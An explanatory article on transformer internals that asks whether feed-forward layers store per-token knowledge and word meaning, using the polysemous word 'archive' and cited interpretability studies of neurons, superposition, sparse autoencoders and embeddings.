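# Do transformer feed-forward layers store per-token knowledge and word meaning?

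## How a transformer processes a word, and what the question asks

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Most later language models, including the GPT series, keep only the half that generates text. They assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. The network is a stack of blocks with the same structure, and each block contains two layers. A self-attention layer moves information between positions in the text. A feed-forward layer (also called an FFN or MLP) then transforms the vector, a list of numbers, at each position separately.

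Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a classic transformer block, and they process one position in the text at a time. In an ordinary transformer, they don't literally contain a separate entry for each word, though their size and the way they process text can suggest that they do. Following a single word through the network shows why. Whether they store knowledge for each word in a looser sense depends on what "for each word" means.

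### The senses of "archive"

The English word "archive" suits the purpose because it has many senses, and a few neighbouring words usually settle which one a writer means. Dictionary.com's entry *archive* covers all of these:

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| a place that keeps records | She spent a week in the city archive. |
| the records themselves | The family archive fills forty boxes. |
| any large body of information | Tree rings are an archive of past rainfall. |
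| backup or long-term storage | Last year's logs are on the tape archive. |
| a file that holds compressed files | Unzip the archive first. |
| a permanent online collection | The newspaper has opened its archive to readers. |
| to deposit something in an archive | The council voted to archive the letters. |
| to compress files into a single file | Archive the folder, then email it. |

The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists also applies "archive" to a single record of lasting value, and includes the theorists' sense of an imagined storehouse of knowledge that governs what a society can say. The Library of Congress's post *What Do you Mean by Archive?* (2014) points out that in web mail, the archive is every message the user has neither deleted nor left in the inbox, without the deliberate selection that archivists practise. The post still finds ideas of longevity, safekeeping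 and order in most uses of the word.

A polysemous word has several related senses, while homonyms are unrelated meanings that share one form, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. "Archive" is polysemous, and its senses go back through French and Latin to a Greek word for a public office. A single stored description of "bank" would have to mix two meanings with little in common. For "archive", a model could plausibly store some content that helps in every context, roughly "material set aside for keeping", and get the rest from the surrounding words.

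A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, and it is polysemantic if it responds to apparently unrelated inputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that most neurons do. This is different from a word having several senses, because a neuron that fires on both legal citations and recipes is polysemantic even if every word that triggers it has only one sense.

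### From text to a starting vector

Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token may be a whole word or part of one, and different models split text differently. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that one version of Llama 3.1 uses four tokens for "Colosseum". Suppose "archive" is a single token, as frequent English words usually are. It then has one entry in the vocabulary, but each place it occurs in a text is a separate position.

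The embedding table gives every token its starting vector. It has one row per vocabulary entry and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the model. In the largest GPT-2, $d$ is 1,600, so the table takes up about 80 million of the model's 1.56 billion parameters. The row for "archive" is the same in "Unzip the archive" and "She searched the city archive". The original transformer also added a position vector, but nothing at this stage reflects the neighbouring words, so later layers have to distinguish the compressed file from the building.

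*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with no blocks, which turns the starting vector directly into a prediction. The best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token in the training text. It can predict "Obama" after "Barack", but after "archive" it would produce the same list of likely next tokens whether the text is about librarians or programmers.

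### Self-attention and the residual stream

The starting vector is the first state of the residual stream at that position. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and all earlier outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. Layers can use different directions in the vector to pass on different information, and what one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that part of the stream at a position is often reserved for information about *other* tokens, so they avoid calling it an embedding of the word.

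Information gets from one position to another through self-attention. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. One head computes

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query of position $i$, and $x_j W_K$ is the key of position $j$. Their product scores how well the two match. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the width of the head, stops large scores from making training unstable. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what travels from $j$ to $i$ once the weights are settled. In "Unzip the archive", a head at "archive" might put a large weight on "Unzip" and add something from that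 position. The sum of all heads then joins the stream:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_i^{(h)} .$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. A position receives information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones.

### The feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer takes $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ as its input. In the plain form of Vaswani and colleagues it computes

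$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; x W_1 + b_1)\, W_2 + b_2 ,$$

and the block ends with $x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, typically to four times its width. Each of the $4d$ resulting numbers belongs to one hidden neuron, and the maximum with zero switches off every neuron whose number is negative. $W_2$ then adds up the contributions of the neurons that remain. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each layer, which the equations here leave out.)

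Most recent models use a gated form. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, of which the best known is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \odot xV\big)\, W_2 , \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden neuron now computes two values from the same input and scales one by the other. The product can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add its contribution to the stream or subtract it. In Shazeer's test, the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 1.677 with the plain layer to 1.636 with SwiGLU. He had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

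Feed-forward layers are commonly said to hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters. The figure comes from a per-layer count in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Over all heads, the attention matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ have $d \times d$ entries each, for a total of $4d^2$. The feed-forward matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ have $d \times 4d$ entries each, for a total of $8d^2$. A gated feed-forward layer has three matrices, so Shazeer cut the hidden width to two thirds to keep the total equal. With his model width of 768, each feed-forward layer has about 4.7 million parameters in either form, against 2.4 million for self-attention. The count leaves out the embedding table. It also measures only capacity, and a large matrix may do general computation as easily as it stores records.

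After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, so the final vector at "archive" is used to predict what comes *after* "archive". Information the layers add about the word is useful to the extent that it improves that prediction or helps at later positions. Because the stream is a sum, the score of a candidate such as "file" is also a sum, with one term from the starting vector and one from every attention head and feed-forward layer.

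### Per position does not mean per vocabulary item

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states formally that the output of a feed-forward layer at position $i$ depends only on the vector at position $i$. This vector, $x_i^{\text{mid}}$, already includes what attention has added from other positions, so the output doesn't depend on the token at position $i$ alone. In "Unzip the archive" and "She searched the city archive", the two occurrences of "archive" enter the first block with the same embedding but reach its feed-forward layer with different vectors, so the same weights can produce different outputs. Each further block adds more information from other positions to the vector.

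If "archive" is the first token of a text, no earlier word can affect it, so every vector at that position depends only on the token, however deep the network. In "The archive would not unzip", the word "unzip" settles the sense of "archive", but the causal mask keeps it from affecting the earlier position. The model can combine the two words only at "unzip" or later. A few models, such as GPT-J, run the attention and feed-forward layers of each block in parallel on the same input. In these models, the first feed-forward layer's output depends only on the token, and context reaches the feed-forward layers from the second block on.

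The arithmetic of a single neuron in a plain layer shows how token and context combine. In the first block, $x^{\text{mid}} = e + c$, where $e$ is the starting vector and $c$ is what attention added. If $w$ is the neuron's column of $W_1$ and $b$ its bias, its activation is

$$\max(0,\; e\cdot w + c\cdot w + b).$$

As an invented example, suppose $e\cdot w$ is 2 for "archive" and 0 for other tokens, and $c\cdot w$ is 1 after words about computing and 0 otherwise. With $b = -1.5$, the neuron fires at every "archive" and at no other token. With $b = -2.5$, it fires only at an "archive" in a text about computing. A small change in one parameter turns a detector for a token into a detector for one of its senses. Even with $b = -1.5$, context affects the activation, which is 0.5 in a text about libraries and 1.5 in one about software. Dependence on the token alone is therefore a matter of degree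 and has to be measured.

### Three hypotheses

The phrase "feed-forward layers store per-token knowledge" can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

Storage is *token-keyed* if a token retrieves the same content in every context. If this were strictly true of a layer, a table with one row per vocabulary entry could replace the layer without any loss to the model. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained transformers whose feed-forward layers receive only the token's starting vector, so a table computed in advance can hold all their outputs. They had to train these models from scratch because the feed-forward input in a conventional transformer includes the output of attention. Conventional transformers may still fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the token accounts for most of what a layer retrieves in at least some layers.

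Storage is *context-keyed* if a token retrieves the content only when it occurs with particular other words. The weights may well hold something about compressed archives, then, but "archive" by itself would not retrieve it. The table would fail, especially on words with several senses. Geva and colleagues, who interpreted each hidden neuron as a memory cell, found that some cells in one model respond to a particular last word and others to a topic.

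The remaining possibility is that storage is *distributed*, meaning that what the model has learned about "archive" is spread over many neurons and both kinds of layer, and no item is stored in a place of its own. Ferrando and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A model may represent one property by a pattern across many neurons, and it may represent more properties than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Attention layers can also store associations. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. They showed that each head's weights amount to a table of how each attended token affects the score of each possible next token. Such a model could learn that "zip" tends to follow when "archive" has appeared earlier.

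"Token-keyed" and "context-keyed" describe what retrieves the content, while "distributed" describes where it is stored. A model could use the token alone to retrieve content spread across a thousand neurons. Locating a fact in certain layers therefore gives little evidence about whether a single token retrieves it, and finding a neuron that fires on one token does not establish that the neuron stores everything about that token. The answer may also vary with depth and with the kind of knowledge.

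### Facts about the world and the meaning of words

"Knowledge" also covers both facts about the world and word meanings. For example, the location of the General Archive of the Indies in Seville is a fact about the world, while part of what "archive" means is that it can refer to a compressed file, which one unzips. The line between the two is blurred, since "archives keep old documents" could count as either, but the clear cases put different demands on a model.

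The Seville fact is about a named thing whose name spans several tokens. Storage keyed strictly to the token "archive" cannot usefully hold this fact, because it would retrieve "Seville" at every occurrence of the word. The model has to combine the words of the name first. Token-keyed storage looks more promising for word meaning, since at least what a word's senses have in common applies wherever the word occurs, but choosing between those senses requires context.

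*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) observes that other researchers had used the standard tools to trace the recall of facts across layers and languages, but not to test whether late-layer vectors still expose the senses of an ambiguous word. Much of the evidence that feed-forward layers store knowledge is therefore about facts, and applying it to word meaning requires a further argument.

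### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens converts an intermediate vector into vocabulary scores by applying the model's final step early. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and found that GPT-2's guesses grew more sensible with depth, but cautioned that the lens reveals only some of what a vector contains. It also works poorly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) got nothing interpretable from it before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and they trained a correction for each layer instead.

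Probing trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from a model's vectors, such as whether "archive" means a building or a file. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the vectors, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that this does not show that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself.

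In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero or to an average and measure what the model can no longer do. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, and that later layers sometimes compensate for the loss, which makes the missing component look less important than it was.

Activation patching replaces a vector from a model's run on one prompt with the corresponding vector from a run on another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If inserting a vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that the outcome depends on the choice of prompts, what exactly the researcher replaces and how success is measured.

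Sparse autoencoders address the problem of polysemantic neurons. A second network learns to rebuild the model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and many of these directions, called features, have a readable meaning. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a dictionary can rebuild the vectors well even if a second training run would not find the same features, although more training data helps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the features that seem most important under ablation often depend on the random numbers used to start training. A feature that looks like "archive, in the sense of a compressed file" is therefore stronger evidence if it reappears in an independently trained dictionary.

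## How a feed-forward layer can act as a memory

A feed-forward layer's formula has the same form as a lookup in a fixed list of records, though the layer has no lookup step like a database's. The formula doesn't determine what the records contain or whether a token can retrieve them without its context. To find out, researchers have had to examine individual neurons in trained models.

### Keys, values and coefficients

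Start from the plain layer, $\max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$. Call column $i$ of $W_1$ the key $k_i$ and row $i$ of $W_2$ the value $v_i$. Both are vectors of width $d$, like the residual stream. The activation of neuron $i$ is then a coefficient that depends on the dot product of the input with the key:

$$c_i = \max(0,\; x\cdot k_i + b_i).$$

The layer's output is the sum of the values, each scaled by its own coefficient:

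$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4d} c_i\, v_i + b_2 .$$

A hidden neuron can be described as a memory cell with a key and a value. The cell multiplies its value by a coefficient, which is larger the better the input matches the key, and adds the result to the residual stream. Training fixes the keys, values and biases, so only the coefficients vary between inputs. This description is exact for any weights, even random ones, so it is not evidence that a layer stores anything.

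Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, pointed out how close this is to a softmax memory, which computes

$$M(x) = \sum_i p_i\, v_i , \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{x\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{x\cdot k_j}} .$$

The weights $p_i$ add up to one, so a better match for one cell lowers the weight of all the others. In a feed-forward layer, the cells are activated independently, so hundreds can be active at once, or none. Replacing the maximum with a softmax and dropping the biases turns the layer into a form of attention whose keys and values are parameters of the model instead of vectors computed from the text.

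Sukhbaatar and colleagues built a model on this idea by removing the feed-forward layers and giving every attention head extra key and value vectors that are the same for every text. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, their large model reached 0.98 bits per character (lower is better) with 114 million parameters, matching a conventional transformer with 209 million. On a related benchmark, the model did poorly without the extra vectors. Adding a softmax to ordinary feed-forward layers also worked less well than their design.

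A store of fixed key-value pairs can therefore replace feed-forward layers, though Geva and colleagues objected that the experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary feed-forward layers do. It also doesn't favour token-keyed storage. Sukhbaatar and colleagues described the extra vectors as holding information that does not depend on the context, which is true of their contents, but retrieval depends on $x$ and therefore on the context.

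In a gated layer, the coefficient of a cell is $\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)$, which uses two input vectors instead of one key. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a strongly active cell still responds to roughly one direction, $u_i + g_i$ if the coefficient is positive and $u_i - g_i$ if it is negative. They therefore count each gated neuron as two cells with opposite values. With that adjustment, the key-value reading also applies to gated layers. It remains in common use, for instance in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a study of neurons that help with arithmetic.

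### Three cells for "archive"

The earlier example of a single neuron extends to a small layer, again with invented numbers. Suppose only three directions of the residual stream matter: one for the token "archive", one for a context about history and one for a context about computing. After attention, the vector at "archive" is (1, 0.8, 0) in "the historian visited the archive" and (1, 0, 0.8) in "unzip the archive". The layer has three cells:

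| Cell | Key | Bias | Coefficient in "the historian visited the archive" | Coefficient in "unzip the archive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | −1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

For cell 2, the match in the first sentence is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and subtracting the threshold of 1.2 leaves 0.6. In the second sentence the match is only 1, which is below the threshold. The layer adds $0.5v_1 + 0.6v_2$ to the stream for the first sentence and $0.5v_1 + 0.6v_3$ for the second. Cell 1 is token-keyed, and its value could hold whatever is useful after any "archive". Cells 2 and 3 are context-keyed. The value of cell 2 could favour words about documents, and the value of cell 3 words about files. The word "archive" alone, with the vector (1, 0, 0), retrieves neither value.

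A softmax over the same scores would give every cell some weight. In the first sentence, which is about a historian, the scores before the cut at zero are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.2, and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.38, 0.42 and 0.19. The computing cell would then supply about a fifth of the output, whereas the cut at zero in a feed-forward layer switches it off completely.

Even with the threshold, cell 2 can activate when only one of its two conditions is met. For example, a history context of strength 1.3 would activate it slightly at a position where the token is not "archive". If the text describes a historian unzipping an archive, so that the vector is (1, 0.8, 0.8), all three cells activate and the layer adds the content for both senses.

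### What the cells of one trained model respond to

Geva and colleagues published the first systematic study of cells in a trained model in 2020. They used a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model has 4,096 cells per layer, or 65,536 in all, and they sampled 160, ten from each layer. For every sentence in the training data, they computed each sampled cell's coefficient after the first word, the first two words, and so on to the end. They kept the 25 sentence openings that activated each cell most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 and labelled each one as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

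The students found at least one pattern for every cell, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, and the examples often ended in the same word. One cell in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, semantic patterns dominated. A cell in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. One of its examples was a passage about the original NBC version of a programme. The passage ended in "archived", but its topic linked it to the cell's other examples, not that word.

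One cell in layer 5 closely resembles cell 1 of the invented example. Of its 25 top examples, 21 end in "press", used in several senses: players press a button, someone speaks to the press, a wrestler performs a "Gorilla press". The cell responds to the word almost regardless of its sense. But one of the other four examples ends in "news", so even this cell doesn't respond to only one token.

Geva and colleagues also tested how much the cells depend on particular words. For each of 1,600 cells, they deleted the first, the last or a random token from each of the top 50 examples and measured the change in the coefficient. Deleting the last token had more effect than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers. This supports a shift from words to topics with depth. The test does not separate token-keyed from context-keyed cells in the lower layers, because deleting "archive"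 would turn off both cell 1 and cell 2. A better test would keep the last token and replace everything before it.

The average of 3.6 patterns per cell also fits poorly with the idea that each cell holds one memory. Some of these patterns may overlap, as a word and its topic do, but the count is early evidence that many cells have more than one use.

### From keys to predictions

If a cell stores an association, its value should predict the word that follows text that activates its key. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embedding matrix, as the logit lens does with whole vectors, to rank the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top token matched the next word in the training example that most strongly activated the key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

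A rate of 3.5% is far above chance, but more than 96% of upper-layer cells still fail the test. The test is strict because it requires an exact match between one token out of about 268,000 and a single example. Some cells fit much better. For example, the value of one cell in layer 15 ranks "part" first, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its top 50 examples.

A single cell rarely determines a layer's output. On 4,000 stretches of new text, between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer were active. In every layer, the layer's top prediction differed from every individual cell's top prediction in at least about 68% of cases. When at least one cell agreed with the layer, the predicted word was a common one, such as "the" or "of", 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual cells may store very frequent patterns whole, while other patterns require a combination of cells.

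The layers combine in a similar way. For about a third of predictions, the model's final answer already ranked first in the residual stream within the bottom few layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top candidate, the new one was rarely the layer's own top candidate and more often a word that neither the layer nor the residual stream had ranked first. So at "archive", we should expect several hundred cells in each layer to contribute small adjustments, with no single record that the model retrieves.

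### Values that promote concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, turned from the keys to the values. Because the residual stream is a sum, the effect of one cell on the probability of a word $w$ is a multiplication:

$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w\cdot x)\;\exp(c_i\; e_w\cdot v_i),$$

where $e_w$ is the output embedding of $w$. The score $e_w\cdot v_i$ is the same for every input, and the context affects only the coefficient $c_i$. If cell 3 gave "file" a score of 2, its coefficient of 0.6 in "unzip the archive" would multiply the weight of "file" by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

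Annotators looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 160 values from the same 16-layer model and 120 values from a 12-layer GPT-2, and marked groups of at least four related tokens. In the first model, 55.1% of the tokens belonged to such a group, compared with 22.7% for random vectors of similar size. In GPT-2, 37% did, compared with 16% for random vectors. One GPT-2 value promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The groups appeared at all depths, including the lower layers where keys and values had failed to match in the earlier study. Both results can hold if a value in a lower layer promotes related words that are not yet the likely next words.

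Whole-layer outputs were harder to interpret than single values. Annotators could assign only 19.7% of the top tokens in the first model and 11.8% in GPT-2 to a group, not counting groups of punctuation and very common words. Adding hundreds of values together evidently hides most of what is readable in each one.

Cells mostly work by raising the scores of candidate words. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the highest score a word received from any of the ten most influential cells averaged 8.5 when the word became the top candidate and stayed there, and 4.0 when it lost the top place. The average score for a displaced word was close to zero, so other words had overtaken it and few cells had pushed it down. In the last few layers, however, some scores were strongly negative.

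An intervention gives causal evidence for this account of values. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 cells that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3 for every input. On prompts that tend to elicit abuse, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, as the values' top tokens would suggest, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Fixing the coefficients bypasses the keys, though, so the experiment doesn't show what normally retrieves those values.

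These scores are for words the model may *produce*. For "archive", a cell of this kind would make the model more likely to continue with "file" or "documents". That tendency is a useful by-product of knowing the word's meaning, but it is much less than a definition.

### Why top examples can mislead

Geva and colleagues inferred what keys respond to from the texts that activate them most, all from one corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this method can support a different, confident description for each corpus. They looked up the sentences that most activated one "neuron", number 221, in BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, and in novels, they described characters pulling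 documents, cards and radios out of pockets and bags.

Across four text collections, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions in the vector space looked just as meaningful as neurons. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the example sets for random directions, 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to each collection occupying its own region of the vector space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction have something in common.

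Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the coordinates of BERT's final output vector for a sentence rather than hidden units of a feed-forward layer, so their result does not transfer directly to memory cells. The method of inspection is the same, however. The 2020 study used one corpus and annotated no random directions, so it cannot show how much of its 65–80% coverage is specific to the cells. The findings on values are better supported because the 2022 study included random vectors.

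### Superposition

A cell may also respond to several unrelated things because the model has more to represent than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in small networks trained on artificial data (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). One network had to pass five features, or properties of the input, through two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a pentagon.

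The directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. The network can tolerate this interference if features are rarely active together, and a threshold, such as setting negative values to zero, filters out some of the noise. Accepting some interference lets the network represent many more features in a high-dimensional space, because a space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

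In an invented example, six unrelated words share four cells, and each word activates a different pair. Each cell therefore responds to three words, and its value adds one point to the correct continuation of each. If "archive" activates cells A and B, its continuation gets two points, those of four other words get one each, and that of the remaining word gets none. The correct continuation wins even though no cell responds only to "archive". Switching off cell A reduces that continuation to one point, which ties it with two others. If all the cells are on and the word assigned to C and D is also present, all four fire and all six continuations tie at two points, so the scheme works only for things that seldom occur together.

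A trained language model's cells may not look like this. Elhage and colleagues found both single-purpose and mixed neurons in their toy networks, and cautioned that it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. They still saw a reason to examine individual neurons. The feed-forward layer applies its threshold to each hidden neuron separately, which somewhat favours aligning features with individual neurons during training, whereas the residual stream has no such preferred directions. In another artificial setting, where the data fell into clusters along separate axes, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of neurons specialised in one cluster each.

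### Is the single neuron the right unit?

Because of superposition, many researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis. They use sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, with only a few units active at a time. For several years, few people systematically checked whether these units were easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

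Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran that comparison on five models with a standard set of automatic tests. In one test, a language model writes a description of a unit from sample texts, then uses the description to predict where else the unit will be active. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the original cells scored 0.71, sparse autoencoder features 0.78 and transcoder features 0.79. Keeping only the ten most active cells at each position raised the cells' score to 0.77. But the cells of a network with random weights scored 0.68, so the test does little to distinguish good units from bad ones.

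One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind from their ten top texts, without knowing where each unit came from:

| Unit | Surface pattern, such as one word | Broader concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward cell | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Feed-forward cell, ten most active only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder feature | 16 | 11 | 23 |

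By this count, about 70% of cells and about 70% of autoencoder features are not interpretable. In the 2020 study, every cell had a pattern, but a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 examples, while Ye and colleagues required a clear pattern in the set as a whole. The model and the texts were also different, and a single rater judging 50 units gives only a rough estimate. Still, the table is a better guide to what a randomly chosen cell in a modern model looks like.

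Neurons compare better with other units when they are judged by their effect on the model's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They replaced the activations of all other units with averages and measured how much of the preference survived. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it, about the same number as with sparse autoencoder features. Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the layer's *output*, which require about a hundred times as many units.

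A mixed cell may also be separable into distinct memories. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits a cell's weight vectors into parts without running any text through the model. Its method, ROTATE, searches for a direction close to the original vector that gives extreme scores to a few vocabulary entries and scores near zero to the rest. It then masks those entries and searches again, 50 times per vector. The resulting directions, called vocabulary channels, are candidates for the separate memories inside one cell.

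Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model wrote texts to fit each channel's description. For 46–71% of the channels, depending on the layer, these texts activated the neuron more than unrelated texts did, compared with 33–49% for features from sparse autoencoders. In a second test, a language model was given a text that had activated a neuron and had to pick which of five channel descriptions explained the activation. It picked the right one for 49–60% of texts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Even with 50 channels per vector, much of what activates a neuron remains unexplained.

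Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights nearly silenced the neuron on the texts assigned to that channel and left its response to other texts almost unchanged. To test the output side, the model put the neuron's value vector into words. Removing a channel from the vector cut the tokens associated with that channel by 87–90%, while removing a different channel raised them slightly. Separate inputs can trigger a neuron through separate channels, but once it fires, it adds its whole value vector to the residual stream. A neuron that responds to both "archive" and "recipe" would therefore promote the continuations of both, and other neurons would have to determine which the model favors, as in the four-cell example.

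Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons in the layers those transcoders imitate. In late layers, more than half of all transcoder activity came from features that closely match a single neuron in both key and value. In early layers, the share was much lower and sometimes near zero. The matching features were also more likely to reappear in an independently trained transcoder, which makes them more credible.

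The same study helps explain why researchers disagree about how interpretable neurons are. At its strongest activations, a neuron is about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature, but over its full range it responds to several distinct groups of texts. Researchers who look only at the top examples will therefore see memory cells that each respond to one kind of text, and will miss the weaker activity that makes up much of the layer's output. Ye and colleagues found that the ten most active neurons at each position accounted for only 16% of the variance of that output. The weaker activity may matter less for behaviour than this figure suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept roughly the 50 strongest neurons, trained a linear correction for the rest, and got closer to the original model's predictions than transcoders did.

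Cells 2 and 3 of the "archive" example are probably idealised. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best signalled each one. The text that activated the best feature most strongly contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while for the best neuron it almost never did. Neurons still separated texts with the phrase from texts without it very well, so they do respond to the combination, but other things activate them more. A phrase is narrower than a topic, and a neuron for "archive" in any text about computing might be more common than one for "zip archive". But in an ordinary feed-forward layer, knowledge tied to a specific pair of words seems to be stored across several neurons acting together, each of which also has other uses.

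## What the token alone determines in the embedding table and first layers

The embedding table looks up a row by token alone, so it returns the same row for "archive" in every text. Whatever that row holds about the word's meaning is available before any attention or feed-forward layer runs, so it is a baseline for judging what the feed-forward layers add.

### Word meaning in the starting vectors

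In principle, the embedding table could hold no meaning. A model could give each token an arbitrary vector that only distinguishes it from the others, and work out its meaning from the surrounding text. In philosophy of language, a similar view of human language is called meaning eliminativism. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that, like BERT, reads text in both directions.

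One study sorted the starting vectors of all 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters with k-means, a method that groups vectors around shared centres. It set aside 74 clusters, mostly of word fragments and symbols, and listed 67 of the other 126 as clear examples of words grouped by meaning. One contains "restaurant", "hotel", "museum" and "stadium", and another "videos", "documents", "films" and "stories". Other clusters follow grammar or spelling, such as words ending in "-ing".

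Labelling clusters by eye is subjective, so Grindrod and Grindrod also used published ratings of words on five measures: pleasantness, concreteness, taboo, the age at which people learn the word, and iconicity, which is how far a word's form resembles its meaning. For each cluster, they calculated how improbable its mix of ratings would be if its words were drawn at random, and compared the result with 100,000 random draws. In one cluster, which includes "horrible" and "disgusting", 270 of the 340 rated words fall in the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with about 63 expected from a random draw.

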